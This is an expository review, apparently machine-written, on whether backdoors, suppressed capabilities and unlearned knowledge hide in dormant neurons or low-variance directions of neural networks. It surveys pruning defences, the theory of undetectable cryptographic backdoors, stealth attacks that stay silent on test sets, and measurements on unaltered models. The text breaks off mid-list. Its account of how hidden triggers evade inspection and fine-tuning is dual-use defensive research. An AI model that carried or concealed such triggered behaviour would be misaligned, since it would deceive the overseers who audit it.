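# Dormant neurons and low-variance subspaces as hiding places for backdoors and latent capabilities

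## Dormant neurons, low-variance directions and backdoors: the basic ideas

A neural network can carry behaviour that ordinary use never brings out. An attacker may have planted it, later training may have hidden it, or it may be left over from knowledge that a developer tried to delete. A long-standing idea in machine-learning security is that such behaviour sits in the parts of the network that ordinary inputs barely use. If the idea is right, a defender could remove the behaviour with little computation by running the network on ordinary inputs, finding the parts that are barely used, and cutting them out. Removing parts of a network, usually by setting them to zero, is called pruning. The idea has several versions, because a "part" can be a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations or a piece of a weight matrix, and "barely used" means something different for each.

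### Neurons, activations, layers and weight matrices

A neural network turns one list of numbers (such as the pixels of an image) into another (such as a score for each possible label) through a series of steps called layers. Each layer holds many neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation on that input. A layer's weights form a table called the weight matrix, with one row per neuron. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) write the layer as $a_i = \phi_i(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$, where $a_{i-1}$ holds the previous layer's activations, $w_i$ the weights, $b_i$ the biases, and $\phi_i$ is the fixed function. Training sets the weights and biases, which don't change afterward, while the activations depend on the input.

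In a transformer, the design behind current language models, "neuron" usually means a unit in the feed-forward block, which in its basic form is two weight matrices with a function between them. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) explain in *Neurons in Large Language Models* that when such a neuron fires, it adds its own row of the second matrix to a running vector that the model carries from layer to layer. Otherwise it adds nothing. Transformers also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and researchers prune those too.

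### Backdoors, suppressed capabilities and unlearned knowledge

A backdoor, or trojan, is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Liu and colleagues reproduced one in a face-recognition network. They pasted the same pair of sunglasses onto the training photos of 180 people and labelled all those photos as one target person. The network reached 97.8% accuracy on clean data (inputs without the trigger) and identified every test face wearing the sunglasses as the target. An owner who tested it only on ordinary photos would have found nothing wrong. In a language model, the trigger can be a word, a phrase or a topic.

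A suppressed capability can exist without a trigger or an attacker. For example, a model that can translate Welsh might learn in later training to say that it cannot. The skill would not appear in ordinary conversation, though the weights may still support it.

Unlearning is training meant to delete chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Unlearned knowledge is whatever part of that chosen knowledge remains afterwards, if any. The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a standard unlearning method to reduce a model's accuracy on a set of cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%. A relearning attack, which is brief fine-tuning to test how much knowledge can be recovered, raised accuracy back to 54.6% on questions that were not in the fine-tuning data.

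### Two meanings of "dormant"

The networks that Liu and colleagues studied use the ReLU function, $\max(x, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In these networks, a neuron is dormant on an input when its output is exactly zero. It then passes nothing on, however large its outgoing weights, so deleting it would not change the network's answer to that input. Their pruning procedure is looser than this definition, since it ranks neurons by average activation over a set of clean inputs and removes them starting with the least active.

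A graded version comes from reinforcement learning, where Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that networks accumulate inactive neurons as training goes on. Their score takes a neuron's mean absolute activation and divides it by the average for its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

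Here $h_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$, $H$ is the number of neurons in the layer, and $D$ is a stated distribution of inputs. A neuron is $\tau$-dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$; the paper uses 0, 0.025 and 0.1. (The paper describes the scores as summing to 1 within a layer, but its formula makes them average 1.) Suppose four neurons have mean absolute activations of 2, 1, 0.96 and 0.04. The layer average is 1, so each neuron's score equals its mean absolute activation, and the fourth neuron is dormant at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.025.

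The exact-zero definition fits current language models poorly because most of them have replaced ReLU with smooth functions such as SiLU, defined as $x\,\sigma(x)$ with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. SiLU turns −1 into about −0.27 and −5 into about −0.03, and it gives exactly zero only when its input is exactly zero. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters with each function and found that 94.8% of the activations were zero with ReLU, compared with 0.0002% with SiLU. The ReLU figure includes both neurons that were silent on a given input and neurons that had died altogether. Many neurons had died, and their incoming weights were less than a thousandth of the average size.

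Current models also use gated layers. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, write such a layer as $W_d((W_u x) \odot \sigma(W_g x))$, where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry and $\sigma$ is now a smooth function such as SiLU. Each neuron's value is the product of two numbers, one of which has passed through $\sigma$. They report that many values in these models are near zero but none is exactly zero. So any count of dormant neurons in a current language model depends on a threshold that the researcher chooses.

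The graded score also has a limitation, because it ignores the weights leading out of the neuron. An activation of 0.04 feeding a weight of 50 contributes as much as an activation of 2 feeding a weight of 1. Sokar and colleagues expect neurons with low activations to matter less than those with high activations, which is reasonable as a tendency, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

### Variance in the data, singular values in the weights

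A behaviour may not correspond to a single neuron, so some researchers study directions instead. A layer's activations on one input can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Given the points for many inputs, principal component analysis finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are called principal components. The ones with high variance are the dominant components, and the ones with low variance are the minor components, or low-variance directions. When Xiao and colleagues applied this analysis to the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using its forget set as the inputs, the first few components held the overwhelming majority of the variance and the rest formed a long tail.

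Low variance and dormancy are different properties. A neuron stuck at 5 on every input has zero variance but is not dormant. Two active neurons can also vary widely while the direction given by their difference has low variance. If their activations are 3 and 3.1 on one input and 8 and 7.9 on the next, each changes by about 5, but their difference changes by only 0.2.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a weight matrix into singular components, using only the weights and no data. Each component takes the part of the incoming activations that lies along one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and outputs the result along one direction of the output space. Spectral pruning can mean removing either low-variance directions or components with small singular values, and one operation can remove what the other keeps.

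For example, suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations on clean data are always $(\pm 10, \pm 0.1)$, with all four combinations of signs equally common. The variance is 100 along axis 1 and 0.01 along axis 2, so axis 1 holds 99.99% of the total. Suppose also that the next weight matrix multiplies axis 1 by 0.1 and axis 2 by 5. Its singular values are 5 and 0.1, and the larger one corresponds to axis 2, which has the lower variance. Finally, suppose a trigger moves the activations to $(10, 2)$.

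| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on clean data | 100 | 0.01 |
| Singular value that reads this axis | 0.1 | 5 |
| Squared change in output if cut, clean data | 1 | 0.25 |
| Squared change in output if cut, triggered input | 1 | 100 |

Pruning by variance removes axis 2, while pruning by singular value removes axis 1. Removing axis 2 does less damage on clean data, even though it has the larger singular value, but on the triggered input axis 2 produces nearly all of the output. The trigger shifted the activation along axis 2 by only about 2, and the weight matrix turned that shift into an output of 10.

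The general rule behind the third row appears in *Zero Sum SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models. If $W$ is the original matrix, $W'$ the pruned one and $X$ the recorded activations, the squared change in output is $\mathrm{tr}\big((W-W')\,C\,(W-W')^\top\big)$ with $C = XX^\top$. The damage depends on the weights removed and on the activations that used to flow through them, and neither alone settles it. (Strictly, $C$ records the size of the activations including their mean, so it matches the variance only when the mean is zero, as it is here.)

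The gap is large in real models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SVD-LLM*, shrank the language model LLaMA-7B by 20% in two ways and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Dropping the smallest singular values of the raw weight matrices raised perplexity from 5.68 to 20,061, which made the model unusable. Rescaling each matrix by its activations before dropping the smallest singular values raised it only to 7.94. *Dobi-SVD* (2025) reports that cutting the activations themselves in Llama-2-7B did less harm than cutting the weights to the same number of components. That fits a finding cited in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025), that a transformer's activations are more concentrated in a few directions than its weights are. A small singular value in the raw weights is therefore weak evidence that a component is idle.

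Low variance doesn't prove that a direction is unused either. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that had learned to output both an easy and a hard feature of its input without error. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one for about 5%.

### Quiet on which inputs?

Every measure of quietness that uses activations depends on the inputs chosen. In the two-neuron example, mixing equal numbers of clean inputs and inputs with the trigger, whose activations are now at $(\pm 10, 2)$, would raise the variance along axis 2 from 0.01 to about 1 with no change to the network. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot build that mixture and has to measure on clean data.

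The choice of clean data matters too. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) reports an attention head in Llama 2-7B that is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Setting the head's output to zero made the model's predictions considerably worse on code but barely affected them on Wikipedia. Pruning heads based on their dormancy on Wikipedia alone would therefore have removed one that the model uses for code.

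Even a large sample can leave it unclear why a neuron is silent. Voita and colleagues ran more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of varied text through OPT-66B, a ReLU language model, and in some layers over 70% of the neurons never fired. They could not tell whether these neurons are incapable of firing or respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in the sample. A neuron reserved for a backdoor trigger would look exactly like one that responds to a rare pattern. Training can also silence neurons. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, show that Muon, a popular training algorithm, can give certain neurons persistently tiny updates until they stop contributing, and they found such dead neurons in openly released models, mostly in early layers. So a quiet region may well contain many dead neurons, whether or not it also contains a backdoor.

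### How researchers score a removal

The main measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. In the sunglasses example, this is the fraction of test faces wearing them that the network labels as the target. Some backdoors have no target and only cause mistakes, such as one that makes a sign reader misread any traffic sign with a Post-It note on it. For these, Liu and colleagues define the attack success rate as $1 - A_{\text{backdoor}}/A_{\text{clean}}$, where $A_{\text{backdoor}}$ and $A_{\text{clean}}$ are the network's accuracy with and without the trigger. Their sign reader had 85% accuracy on clean data and an attack success rate of 99.2%, so it read fewer than one in a hundred of the signs with a note correctly. For suppressed skills and unlearned knowledge, the main measure is accuracy on the hidden subject.

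Accuracy on clean data has to stand beside that number, since wrecking the whole network also brings a targeted backdoor's success rate down.

A third measurement is the damage from removing an equal number of parts at random. Large networks tolerate a lot of removal, so without this comparison a successful removal cannot show that quiet parts were the right ones to choose. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the comparison for attention heads in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. They scored heads much as Sokar and colleagues scored neurons, dividing the average size of a head's output by the average for its layer, and compared removing the low scorers with removing random heads. With the best of their scores for each of 14 models, they could remove about 12% of heads on average and keep accuracy on a general-knowledge exam within 1% of the original.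 They chose the heads separately for each input, though, so the result does not mean that 12% of the heads are permanently dispensable. A backdoor experiment also needs the random comparison for the attack success rate, because if random removal lowers it just as much, the backdoor was merely fragile.

### Three claims to test

The case for pruning quiet parts bundles together three claims that can come apart:

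1. Hidden behaviour sits in parts of the network that are quiet on clean data.
2. It sits only there.
3. Removing those parts removes the behaviour.

Gu and colleagues provided the original evidence that backdoors sit in the quiet parts of a network when they found that triggered inputs activated neurons that clean inputs left dormant. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their face and speech networks, which suggested to them that backdoors occupy spare capacity. But the attackers in those experiments had no reason to put the backdoor anywhere else. When Liu and colleagues assumed that the defender would prune dormant neurons, they managed to train networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. They also point out that a trigger could work by silencing neurons that clean inputs activate, or by making a shared neuron fire harder than usual. Backdoors are therefore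 not always confined to the quiet parts of a network. How often behaviour is confined there when nobody arranged it with pruning in mind is an empirical question.

Removing the quiet parts of a network can disable a hidden behaviour even when the behaviour isn't located only in those parts. For example, a quiet neuron might detect the trigger while busy neurons do the rest, and removing that neuron would be enough. Removal can also fail when the behaviour does sit in quiet parts, either because busy parts can produce it too or because enough of it remains for a little fine-tuning to restore it.

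Pruning dormant neurons or low-variance directions could either remove a suppressed capability or restore it. For example, if a model can speak Welsh but has been trained to deny it, pruning would delete the Welsh if those components encode it, but would bring it back if they encode the learned denial.

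## What theory says about where hidden behaviour can sit

Fine-tuning changes each weight according to how much that weight affects the network's errors on the training examples. A neuron that never fires on those examples can't affect the errors, so fine-tuning leaves its weights, and whatever they encode, unchanged. This is the main theoretical reason to look for hidden behaviour in dormant neurons. The argument is exact for ReLU networks, but it applies only to the neuron's own weights, not to the whole backdoor.

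### Why fine-tuning misses a silent neuron

Gradient descent, the standard training method, computes for each weight how fast the error $L$ would change if that weight changed slightly. This rate is the gradient, and a weight whose gradient is zero stays put. Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weights $w$ and bias $b$. When the previous layer's activations are $x$, the neuron computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ and outputs $a = \max(z, 0)$. Suppose $z$ is negative on every clean input. Then

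$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\cdot x = 0,$$

because $\mathbf{1}[z>0]$ equals 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In plain terms, nudging $w$ leaves $z$ negative and the output at zero, so the error doesn't move. The same goes for the bias. An outgoing weight $v$ adds $va$ to the sum $z'$ of some neuron in the next layer, so its gradient is $\frac{\partial L}{\partial z'}\cdot a$, which is zero because $a$ is. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore leaves both sides of the neuron exactly as the attacker left them, however long it runs. Liu and colleagues gave a verbal version of this argument to explain why fine-tuning alone can fail against a backdoor.

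The derivation holds only if the neuron is silent on every fine-tuning input. A neuron with a low average activation that fires on one image in a thousand still gets an update from that image. Weight decay, which is common in training, also shrinks all weights slightly at each step, regardless of their gradients. And the smooth activation functions in current language models are never completely flat over a whole range. SiLU still has a slope of about −0.03 at −5, so a nearly silent neuron can still learn slowly.

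A larger gap is that the backdoor involves more than the dormant neuron. Earlier layers have to detect the trigger, and later layers have to turn the neuron's output into an answer. Fine-tuning can change both through neurons that are active on clean data. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning alone cut the attack success rate from 99% to 92% on traffic signs, from 77% to 43.5% on speech, and from 100% to 0% on faces. The face network did have dormant backdoor neurons, so having them evidently doesn't guarantee that a backdoor survives fine-tuning.

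The argument also applies to suppressed capabilities. If some neurons fire only on Welsh text, further training on English alone gives them no gradient. Dormancy protects knowledge targeted by unlearning much less, because unlearning usually trains on the forget set itself, and the neurons that hold the knowledge presumably fire on that set.

### How one direction can be both the quietest and the loudest

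Some researchers describe backdoors as quiet and others find them because they stand out. Both descriptions can be true of the same network, because they refer to different data. Suppose a direction in activation space reads 10 on every triggered input and 0 on every other input, and suppose a share $p$ of the inputs contains the trigger. The mean reading is $10p$ and the mean squared reading is $100p$, so the variance is

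$$100p - (10p)^2 = 100\,p(1-p).$$

Let every other direction have a variance of 1.

| Share of triggered inputs | Variance along the backdoor direction | Compared with the other directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean data) | 0 | quietest |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | quietest |
| 1% | 0.99 | about level |
| 5% | 4.75 | loudest |

The network is the same in every row. Someone who receives a finished model and tests it on clean data is in the top row, while someone who holds the poisoned training set may well be in the bottom one. Spectral-signature detection uses the poisoned training set and relies on a lemma about how far apart the poisoned and clean examples must be. But contaminated data are a problem for a defender who wants to prune low-variance directions, because if 5% of the inputs in the sample were triggered, the procedure would keep the backdoor direction and cut something else.

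The size of the shift also matters. A trigger that moved the reading by 3 instead of 10 would need to appear in about 13% of inputs before its direction had more variance than the others. One that moved it by less than 2 would never reach that point, since $p(1-p)$ is at most one quarter. So a weak trigger signal can stay in the low-variance part of the space even on poisoned data.

### Spare capacity

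*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalizes the intuition that backdoors occupy spare capacity. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers a learner can choose from, and $h^*$ the one that gives the true labels. The memorization capacity is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ separate sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ such that, whatever label each set is given, some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ gives those labels and still agrees with $h^*$ on ordinary data with probability 1. Loosely, it counts the extra facts a learner could memorize without changing its behaviour on ordinary data. It can't exceed the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, which is the largest number of points that the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way.

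Manoj and Blum study a two-label problem in which the attacker adds mislabelled, triggered examples to the training set and the learner picks the classifier with the fewest training errors. They prove that a backdoor attack can succeed if the memorization capacity, counting only sets of inputs that a permitted trigger can produce, is at least 1, and cannot succeed if it is 0. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ different triggers at once. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data, so their share of the training set can shrink towards zero as clean data is added.

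One of their cases matches the pruning idea exactly. If clean data occupy only $s$ of the $d$ dimensions available to a linear classifier, the capacity is at least $d - s$, and the attacker can put the trigger in a direction where clean data do not vary. For example, let the clean inputs be $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, with the sign of the first number as the true label, and let the classifier output the sign of $x_1 + w x_2$. Every value of $w$ fits the clean data equally well, because $x_2$ is always 0. If the trigger adds 5 to $x_2$, the input $(-1, 0)$ becomes $(-1, 5)$, and any $w$ above 0.2 flips its predicted label. When there are enough spare dimensions, even a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know which dimensions the clean data use. A defender who deleted $x_2$ would remove this backdoor without changing any prediction on clean data.

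If clean data fill a convex region and the trigger keeps inputs inside it, a linear classifier has zero capacity for a backdoor, because any change to the dividing line would mislabel some clean inputs.

Spare capacity can exist even without an unused direction. In another of their examples, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the classifier can switch its label up to $d$ times over that interval, while the true labelling needs only $s$ switches. The capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down. With 10 switches available and 4 needed, the learner can memorize at least 3 exceptions, even though there is only one dimension and the data cover all of it. The theorems show whether there is room for a backdoor, but not which neurons would hold it.

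### A single neuron and a large test set

High-dimensional geometry gives a separate reason to expect that a quiet hiding place exists. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, prove that a network can contain one ReLU unit that responds strongly to a chosen input yet outputs exactly zero on a whole test set that the attacker has never seen. The probability of this rises with the dimension $n$ of the layer's activation space. In the ideal case it is at least

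$$1 - \frac{M}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\Gamma((n+1)/2)}\cdot\frac{(1-c^2)^{(n-1)/2}}{c},$$

where $M$ is the number of test inputs and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The activations of all test inputs lie in a ball, and the unit is certain to stay silent on any input that reaches less than a fraction $c$ of the ball's radius in the trigger's direction. Take 10,000 test inputs and $c = 0.5$. The formula guarantees nothing at 20 dimensions, a probability of about 1.5% at 50, and one of 99.95% at 100. The reason is that in many dimensions a randomly chosen direction is almost at right angles to any given test input, so hardly any test input reaches far along it. More testing helps little, because $M$ is only a multiplier while the dimension is in the exponent.

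The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the size of the ball and can find a real input whose activations land close to an arbitrary chosen point. The guarantee weakens quickly as the activations land further from that point. In an example from Tyukin and colleagues with 200 dimensions and 2,500 test inputs, the guaranteed probability is 95.6% if the activations miss the chosen point by 1% of its distance from the centre. It falls to 10.5% if they miss by 5%, and at 10% there is no guarantee.

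Finding no bad behaviour on a large test set is therefore weak evidence that a silent neuron is harmless. This result is not an argument against pruning, though, because pruning the most dormant neurons first would remove a neuron that outputs zero on every test input early on.

### Busy neurons can carry a backdoor too

These arguments don't prove that a backdoor must sit in dormant neurons or low-variance subspaces. As Liu and colleagues noted, it can also work by making a shared neuron fire more strongly than usual, because a ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit. Suppose a neuron ranges between 0 and 3 on clean inputs and reaches 10 on triggered ones. If the score for the attacker's label is the activation minus 5 and the rival label's score is 0, the attacker's label wins on every triggered input and no clean one. The neuron is neither dormant nor low in variance, and if other labels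 depend on it, pruning it reduces ordinary accuracy.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, sketch a network in which an entire layer works this way. The layer has random incoming weights, and the network decides by comparing the layer's average activation with a threshold. On an ordinary input, the ReLU inputs are centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 1, so the average activation is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. A trigger that triples the standard deviation raises the average activation to about 1.20, which flips the answer if the threshold lies between the two averages. About half the neurons fire in both cases, and the attacker reserves none of them for the trigger.

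Hidden behaviour can survive fine-tuning without sitting in inactive neurons. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network of on-off units so that gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network runs three copies of the original and takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight alters at most one vote, which can't change the answer, so every gradient is zero even though all three copies are active on every input. Trained networks don't have this structure, but the proof shows that a zero gradient doesn't require low activity.

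### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The same paper raises a more general obstacle to any defence that starts by locating the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. They prove undetectability in two settings, which differ in what the inspector is allowed to see.

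An attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from an inspector who can only query the model. The method uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and gives the attacker's chosen answer when it finds one. The proof assumes, as nearly all cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An inspector who reads the weights might notice the signature check, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

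When the inspector can see every weight and all the training data, the result covers only networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. If the network uses cosine units, detecting the backdoor would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. If it uses ReLU units, detection would require an efficient way to find a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph, which most researchers believe is impossible.

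The ReLU version is particularly hard to detect with spectral methods. Its secret is a direction along which the random weights vary more than they should, and the trigger pushes the input in that direction. Ranking directions by variance may not expose it, because the layer has roughly as many neurons as the input has dimensions. With so few neurons per dimension, many directions show high variance by chance.

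*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to networks trained by any method, provided the developer scrambles the network before release. The backdoor is then undetectable even to an inspector with full access. The proof needs one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. The extension to language models also assumes a function that can hide messages in ordinary-looking text. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) still calls this kind of obfuscation impractical.

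### Removal without detection

An undetectable backdoor can sometimes be removed. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen and does no harm if there are none. Their method relies on regularities in the correct answers and does not examine the model's internals.

Suppose the correct answers follow a straight line, and an attacker has corrupted the model's answer at the input 4. The defender queries the model at two random inputs, 10 and 16, and gets 31 and 49. The line through those points has slope 3, so the correct answer at 4 is 13, and the defender has found it without using the corrupted answer. Random inputs are usually safe because the attacker can't corrupt many inputs without lowering the model's overall accuracy, which the defender can check. Repeating the procedure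 and taking the median corrects for the occasional corrupted input. With many dimensions, the defender picks two points on a line through the input in question, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. The number of queries does not depend on the dimension, but small errors in the model's answers grow roughly in proportion to the dimension.

The guarantee holds whatever the attacker did to the model, but only if the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function built from a few simple components, such as a shallow decision tree. The defender must also know how the inputs are distributed. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence for real systems. Nobody has a comparable description of the correct answers to open-ended questions, so the method in its current form doesn't apply to chatbots. It shows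 that a defence can work even when the defender doesn't know where a backdoor sits. Pruning also tries to remove backdoors without locating them, but it offers no guarantee, since the defender cuts quiet parts without first establishing that they contain anything.

### How far constructed networks resemble trained ones

Goldwasser and colleagues called their 2022 construction for random layers a proof of concept, because developers normally train a network's random initial weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adds that the weights of a pre-trained model follow no known distribution, so there is no clear standard for what "looks normal", and that a single-layer construction avoids having to carry a hidden signal through many layers. Draguns and colleagues compiled cryptographic functions into a transformer in 2024, but according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*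 (2026), that design is not fully undetectable to someone who can read the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger guarantee for deeper networks, which would hold even against an inspector with unlimited computing power.

Most backdoors that researchers test enter a model through poisoned training data, where the cryptographic results have a firm limit. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. A training procedure that installs such a rule has learned it from examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. Poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

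Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with triggers made of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One secret rule checked whether the number in a particular position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. Another rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. With this rule, both the attacker's models and the defender's reconstructions stayed at about 50%, or chance, although the attacker's models had largely memorized their training examples.

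The proof assumes the defender has labelled trigger examples, which clean data alone don't supply. Kaneko also tried generating them from the backdoored model with an existing search method. When the trigger consisted of one or two strings, the generated examples worked as well as correctly labelled ones, but with ten strings, most attempts failed. The search also started from the exact sentence the backdoor was meant to produce, which a defender may not know in practice. Even learning the trigger rule would not reveal which neurons carry it.

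## Measurements on unaltered networks: does low variance mean low importance?

Dormant neurons and low-variance subspaces could in theory hide unwanted behaviour, but a defender also needs to know whether the network uses them for ordinary tasks. If it does, pruning them will harm performance whether or not they contain a backdoor. Researchers can measure that harm by removing them from networks with nothing planted in them and recording how performance changes.

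### An easy feature and a hard one

The cleanest test trains a network on two tasks that differ in difficulty but not in importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small four-layer networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. One output was trained to compute an easy feature, the value of a single input. Another was trained to compute a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Changing any one of those four inputs reverses the answer, so no single input predicts it alone. The remaining inputs were noise.

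The networks answered both questions perfectly on inputs they had not seen. The researchers then used each feature's value to predict the activations in the last hidden layer. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, which are the figures Lampinen and colleagues gave in 2025.

Interventions in the 2024 paper showed that the network used the low-variance direction, which the correlation alone could not show. Each intervention pushed the network's activations along a feature's direction by adding a multiple of the difference between the average activations with the feature present and with it absent. Pushing along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature on every input, and didn't change its answers about the easy feature unless the push was extremely large. Reversing the answer also took a smaller push for the hard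 feature than for the easy one.

When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. When they removed the top components instead, accuracy on the easy feature fell first, and the hard feature survived more cuts. Adding easy features pushed the hard one further down the ranking. It aligned with the third component when the network had one easy feature to learn, and with the sixth when it had four. A defender who pruned this network's minor components would first remove its ability to identify the hard feature, even though nobody had deliberately hidden that ability.

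Lampinen and colleagues trace the gap to two main causes. First, networks learn easy features earlier. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Second, networks can compute a hard feature through several intermediate steps, which spreads its variance over more directions. When they trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

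A feature present in 10% of the training examples also accounted for less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, though the networks got both right. Part of this difference follows from the $p(1-p)$ formula for variance, which gives 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one if both shift the activations equally. A backdoor trigger is usually rare in the training data, so it could have low variance even if the attacker made no effort to hide it. But many triggers are also simple patterns, such as a pair of sunglasses, which would tend to raise their variance.

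The bias towards easy features has exceptions. Small transformers trained on letter sequences mostly showed it too. But in ResNets (image networks with shortcut connections between layers), an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour when each image held one object, even though shape was harder to learn. In the small networks, dropout, which silences random neurons during training, reversed the bias under some common training algorithms. Low variance is not a reliable sign that a feature is either complex or unimportant.

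These were small networks on artificial tasks, where the researchers knew exactly what each network had to compute. The evidence from language models is less controlled but supports the same conclusion. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports more than 40 compression experiments on transformers at two scales, and concludes that principal component analysis, activation magnitude (which dormancy scores also measure) and output variance are all poor guides to which parts matter.

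Searching for hidden behaviour has the same problem as pruning. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are a popular tool for breaking activations into interpretable pieces. They are trained to minimize squared reconstruction error, and Lampinen and colleagues point out that this favours high-variance features. An auditor who relied on such a tool could overlook a low-variance feature that the model depends on.

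### Small singular values

Singular values need a baseline, because even a matrix of pure noise has some large ones and some small ones. If the entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, a large matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns ($m \le n$) has nearly all its singular values between

$$\sigma\sqrt{n}\,\big(1 - \sqrt{m/n}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\sqrt{n}\,\big(1 + \sqrt{m/n}\big).$$

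The Marchenko–Pastur law gives these limits and the distribution between them. For a matrix with 1,024 rows, 4,096 columns and a standard deviation of 0.02, the band runs from 0.64 to 1.92. Since a network's weights start out random, a singular value outside the band, whether 0.3 or 5, is a sign that training put it there. In a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so no singular value can fall below the band.

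Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared this baseline with the weights of BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B. Many matrices had singular values above the band, and some also had values below it. They then checked whether the corresponding directions matched the principal components of the activations entering the matrix. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment and chance would give about 0.1, one BERT matrix scored above 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and much lower inside the band. The score takes the best match among all the principal components, though, so it doesn't show whether the matching component had high or low variance.

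Removal gives more direct evidence. Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups, from the largest tenth to the smallest. They then set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type in Pythia and measured the rise in perplexity. Losing the largest tenth did serious damage everywhere. The rest depended on the type of matrix:

- In the query, key and value matrices, which attention heads use to choose positions in the text and copy information from them, the damage shrank steadily towards the small end.
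- The attention-output matrices, which pass on what the heads have copied, were less sensitive overall. Their singular values had stayed close to the random band.
- In the up- and down-projections, the two matrices of the feed-forward block, losing the smallest tenth did more damage than losing a group from the middle.

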